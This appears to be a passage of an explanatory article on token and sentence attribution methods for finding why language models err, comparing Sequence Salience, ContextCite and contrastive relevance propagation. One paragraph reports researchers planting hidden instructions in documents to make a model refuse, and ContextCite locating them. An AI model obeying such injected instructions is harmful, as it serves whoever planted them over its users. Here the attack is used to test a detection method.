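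| Occlusion, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive scores helped significantly more than ordinary ones. But the gain is about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 of the roughly 800 answers in each row. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of nearly five points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer would need the scores, the students did little better than chance.

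### Finding the faulty line in a prompt

Developers often correct a generative model by rewriting its prompt instead of retraining it. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the tool scores all the preceding tokens by the length of the gradient or by gradient times input. It then adds up the scores for each word, sentence or paragraph, so a long prompt becomes a heat map of a few dozen segments. The user can edit the prompt and immediately see the new answer and its scores.

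In one example, a developer prompts a model to recommend dishes. The prompt contains three sample recommendations, followed by a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model correctly notes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs but still calls it "worth trying". When the developer selects this recommendation, the darkest colour appears on a line in the second sample, which notes that onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line reads "You have to try it", apparently a copying mistake. The developer corrects it and runs the prompt again.

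The heat map led the developer to the right part of the prompt, but it highlighted a correct line most strongly, and the developer had to notice the mistake below it. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much time the tool saves compared with rereading the prompt.

A better-looking heat map can be misleading. In another example, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong, and its importance scores were spread evenly over all the earlier numbers. After the developer removed some annotations from the prompt, the scores concentrated on the numbers needed for the calculation, but the answer was still wrong.

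Adding up scores also favours long segments, especially with gradient length, which is never negative. A paragraph of 100 unimportant tokens can outrank one decisive word. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it was minor in the cases they tried. They also warn that most scoring methods don't predict what will happen when the input changes, and recommend using the scores only as hints about where to look. It is therefore important that the tool makes it easy to edit and rerun the prompt.

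### ContextCite

A second tool measures the effect of removing text directly. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, consider a model that answers a question using documents in its prompt, and ask which sentences of the documents led to a particular statement in the answer. The method resembles LIME, with sentences in place of words:

1. It makes a number of copies of the documents, usually between 32 and 256, and removes each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half.
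2. For each copy, it calculates the probability p that the model would write the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. It converts p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the sentences to these values with Lasso and uses the weights as scores.

ContextCite can use fewer runs than occlusion because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Removing sentences at random also helps when two sentences contain the same fact, as with the two words of praise, because some copies of the text lack both.

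Scores like ContextCite's are more useful for finding errors than the citations that many chatbots print, because they are meant to identify the text that caused a statement rather than text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the documents may support its statement, but the misread sentence should still get a high score.

ContextCite was tested on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences it scored highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi. ContextCite has an advantage in this comparison because it learns its scores from deletions, and the test also consists of deletions.

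Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to make the model misbehave, for example by refusing to answer. When such an attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets contained only about 20 prompts each. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden instruction, so that sentence probably was the cause and the score was right.

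### Looking for the first wrong token

These examples were mostly chosen to suit the tools. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) tried contrastive scores on errors that models made on four ordinary benchmarks. They used Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, for the agent tasks and mainly Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million, for the others.

To explain an error as a choice between two tokens, they first had to find both. They defined the error token as the first token where the answer goes wrong. Four large language models, including GPT-5.2, each proposed one, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. On three of the benchmarks, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

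The alternative had to correct the answer when it replaced the error token. The researchers looked for it among the model's ten most probable tokens at that point, then among those of a larger model from the same family, and chose one by hand if both searches failed. They also required a logit difference of more than 1 between the two tokens, so the model assigned the error token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

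| Benchmark | Task | Average input, in tokens | Failures | With a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using apps as an agent | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Overall, about a fifth of the failures were usable. The researchers excluded most of the others because no single replacement token corrected the answer, which was the case for 67% of all failures on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2. In the code benchmark, they couldn't locate the error token in 43% of failures. The method therefore covers only errors that changing one token could correct, and these may have simpler causes than the rest.

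For each usable pair, Tan and colleagues scored the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for models with attention, starting from the logit difference. A positive score means a token favours the error, and a negative score means it favours the alternative. The researchers left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, which often get very high scores whatever the text is about.

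Two of them then read the heat maps and decided whether each one revealed the cause of the failure. If it didn't, they looked at a graph of how the scores moved through the layers. For three of the benchmarks, the heat map alone was enough in most cases. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word, but some heat maps showed too much weight on an irrelevant one. In one coding task, for example, a function had to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order. The model wrote "range(a" where it needed "range(min". The "(a" in the function's first line had a high score, and the model had apparently copied it.

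In mathematics, the graphs left a large share of the failures unexplained. One model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. All the numbers it needed were in the text, and scoring each of them can't show where the calculation went wrong.

These readings are more informative if different people read the heat maps the same way. Before the two annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on whether a heat map or graph explained the failure in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the code cases. They agreed on which of three types of pattern it showed in only 39%, 40% and 58%. After the discussion, agreement was measured only on code, where it rose to 88% on the first question and 83% on the second. The annotators also knew that every answer was wrong and which word should have prevented the error, so they could easily find too little weight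 on that word. Mixing in heat maps of correct answers, without telling the annotators which were which, would have shown whether the patterns distinguish failures.

The number of cases is also unclear. The table's rates imply about 145 usable failures outside GAIA2, but an appendix refers to "all 57".

### The forbidden comma

One of the IFEval prompts asks for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The error token is the comma, the alternative is "and", and the quantity to explain is

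Δ = logit(",") − logit(" and")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening phrase, including "golden halls", contributes +3 because a comma often follows such phrases. If the instruction contributes −0.5, Δ is 2.5 and the model writes the comma, but if it contributes −4, Δ is −1 and "and" becomes more likely. A model that follows the instruction should therefore give "commas" a clearly negative score.

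Tan and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B did so and Qwen3-0.6B did not, and they conclude that the smaller model gave the instruction too little weight. But in an appendix comparing scoring methods on the same example, they write that relevance propagation gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while plain gradients pointed to "Japan" and "Shakespearean". They take this as a sign that relevance propagation is more faithful.

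The two descriptions are compatible if "commas" had a large positive score, meaning that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. That would be a different fault from ignoring the instruction. Making the instruction more prominent might help a model that ignores it, but might make commas even more likely if the word "commas" triggers them. A developer could check by deleting the instruction and seeing whether the comma becomes less likely. Rewording the instruction as "use only full stops" would test the same idea while keeping the rule.

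### What masking two tokens proves

For 60 of the failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the error token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Scoring method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| The version of relevance propagation they used | 1.7 | 100% |
| An older version | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

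This shows that the model's choice depended on the text at the top of the list and relevance propagation found such text faster than gradients did. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scores to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite.

However, the test has no comparison with randomly chosen tokens. Some of these choices may have been easy to change, and masking any two words of a short instruction can change what a model writes next. A change also counted as a success if the model switched to a different wrong token. Even the right token here doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is correct.

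The test is also of little use for checking the most common diagnosis, that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, because masking removes the words that favour the error. To check whether the model gave too little weight to an instruction, one would have to strengthen the instruction, for instance by repeating it at the end of the prompt, and see whether the error disappears more often than after repeating an unrelated sentence.

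Tan and colleagues also gave larger models the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, and the larger models corrected most of them. In the corrected cases, the scores shifted towards negative values, which the researchers see as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Much of this shift is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to Δ, so their total will usually turn negative when a larger model favours the right token and Δ turns negative. It is more informative that scores for the instruction, which had not favoured the right token in the smallest model, clearly did so in the larger ones.

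### What a score has to specify

Even a faithful score can mislead someone who uses it to answer the wrong question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, so they can get most of the credit for "noir". It would be wrong to conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered, because the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

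Word-importance scores could easily mislead a developer who finds an invented fact in a summary. If the high scores are all on the model's own earlier words, the source document will seem to have played no part, even if it did. To check, the developer has to keep the earlier words in the input but score only the document.

Nguyen argues that anyone who reports scores for a generative model should specify five things. The table lists these for two of the methods above.

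| What to specify | Contrastive scores for the comma | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity being divided up | Difference between two logits | Probability of the statement, rescaled |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | The question and the answer so far |
| The output being explained | One token | One statement or the whole answer |
| How the model generates text | Token by token | Token by token |
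| What can receive a score | The prompt and the answer so far | Sentences in the documents |

The fourth item matters because some newer models start with masked or noisy text and fill it in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. One can therefore also ask which step determined the answer.

To see how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers that a small model gave to 120 factual questions. When all tokens could receive a score, the model's own earlier output got 29% of the total (ignoring signs) and the question got 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Restricting scores to the prompt changed about two of its five top-ranked tokens. Switching from the output token's logit to its probability or log probability also changed the ranking, with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between the three versions.

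The same experiments showed that integrated gradients were inaccurate on this model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the text, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 47%. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended taking more steps when the total is off, but here the error rose from 56% at 20 steps to 121% at 50 before it fell. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17% at 200 steps.

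The scores can still rank tokens usefully when their total is wrong. Deleting tokens in order of their scores worked better than deleting them at random for 91% of the output tokens. The size of the error in the total was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed, so checking the total is a poor way to judge whether to trust a ranking.

### Larger models and closed models

Tan and colleagues only studied models below 8 billion weights because their computing power was limited. The largest models of 2026 are far bigger, and the errors in this study may not be typical of theirs, since even Qwen3-4B corrected most of the instruction failures of its smallest relative. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Tan and colleagues switched off for every benchmark except GAIA2. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval failures, 16 got the same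 labels, but in four others the reasoning led to a different pair of tokens.

Relevance propagation and gradients also require access to a model's weights, which companies don't provide for closed models. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it with a Llama model of 70 billion weights. It can't be used with a service that returns only text, but a developer can still remove a suspected sentence, generate several new answers and count how often the error comes back. Nguyen points out that this test differs from rescoring the original answer, because the model may now write something else entirely. The test is often more relevant than rescoring for someone who wants to fix a prompt.

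Developers can also ask a model why it made a mistake. This takes only one more prompt and works with closed models, but the model's explanation, like a heat map, may be plausible without being faithful. Tan and colleagues compared relevance propagation only with other scoring methods. It would be useful to give one group of developers the heat map and another the model's own explanation, then count how many errors each group fixed.
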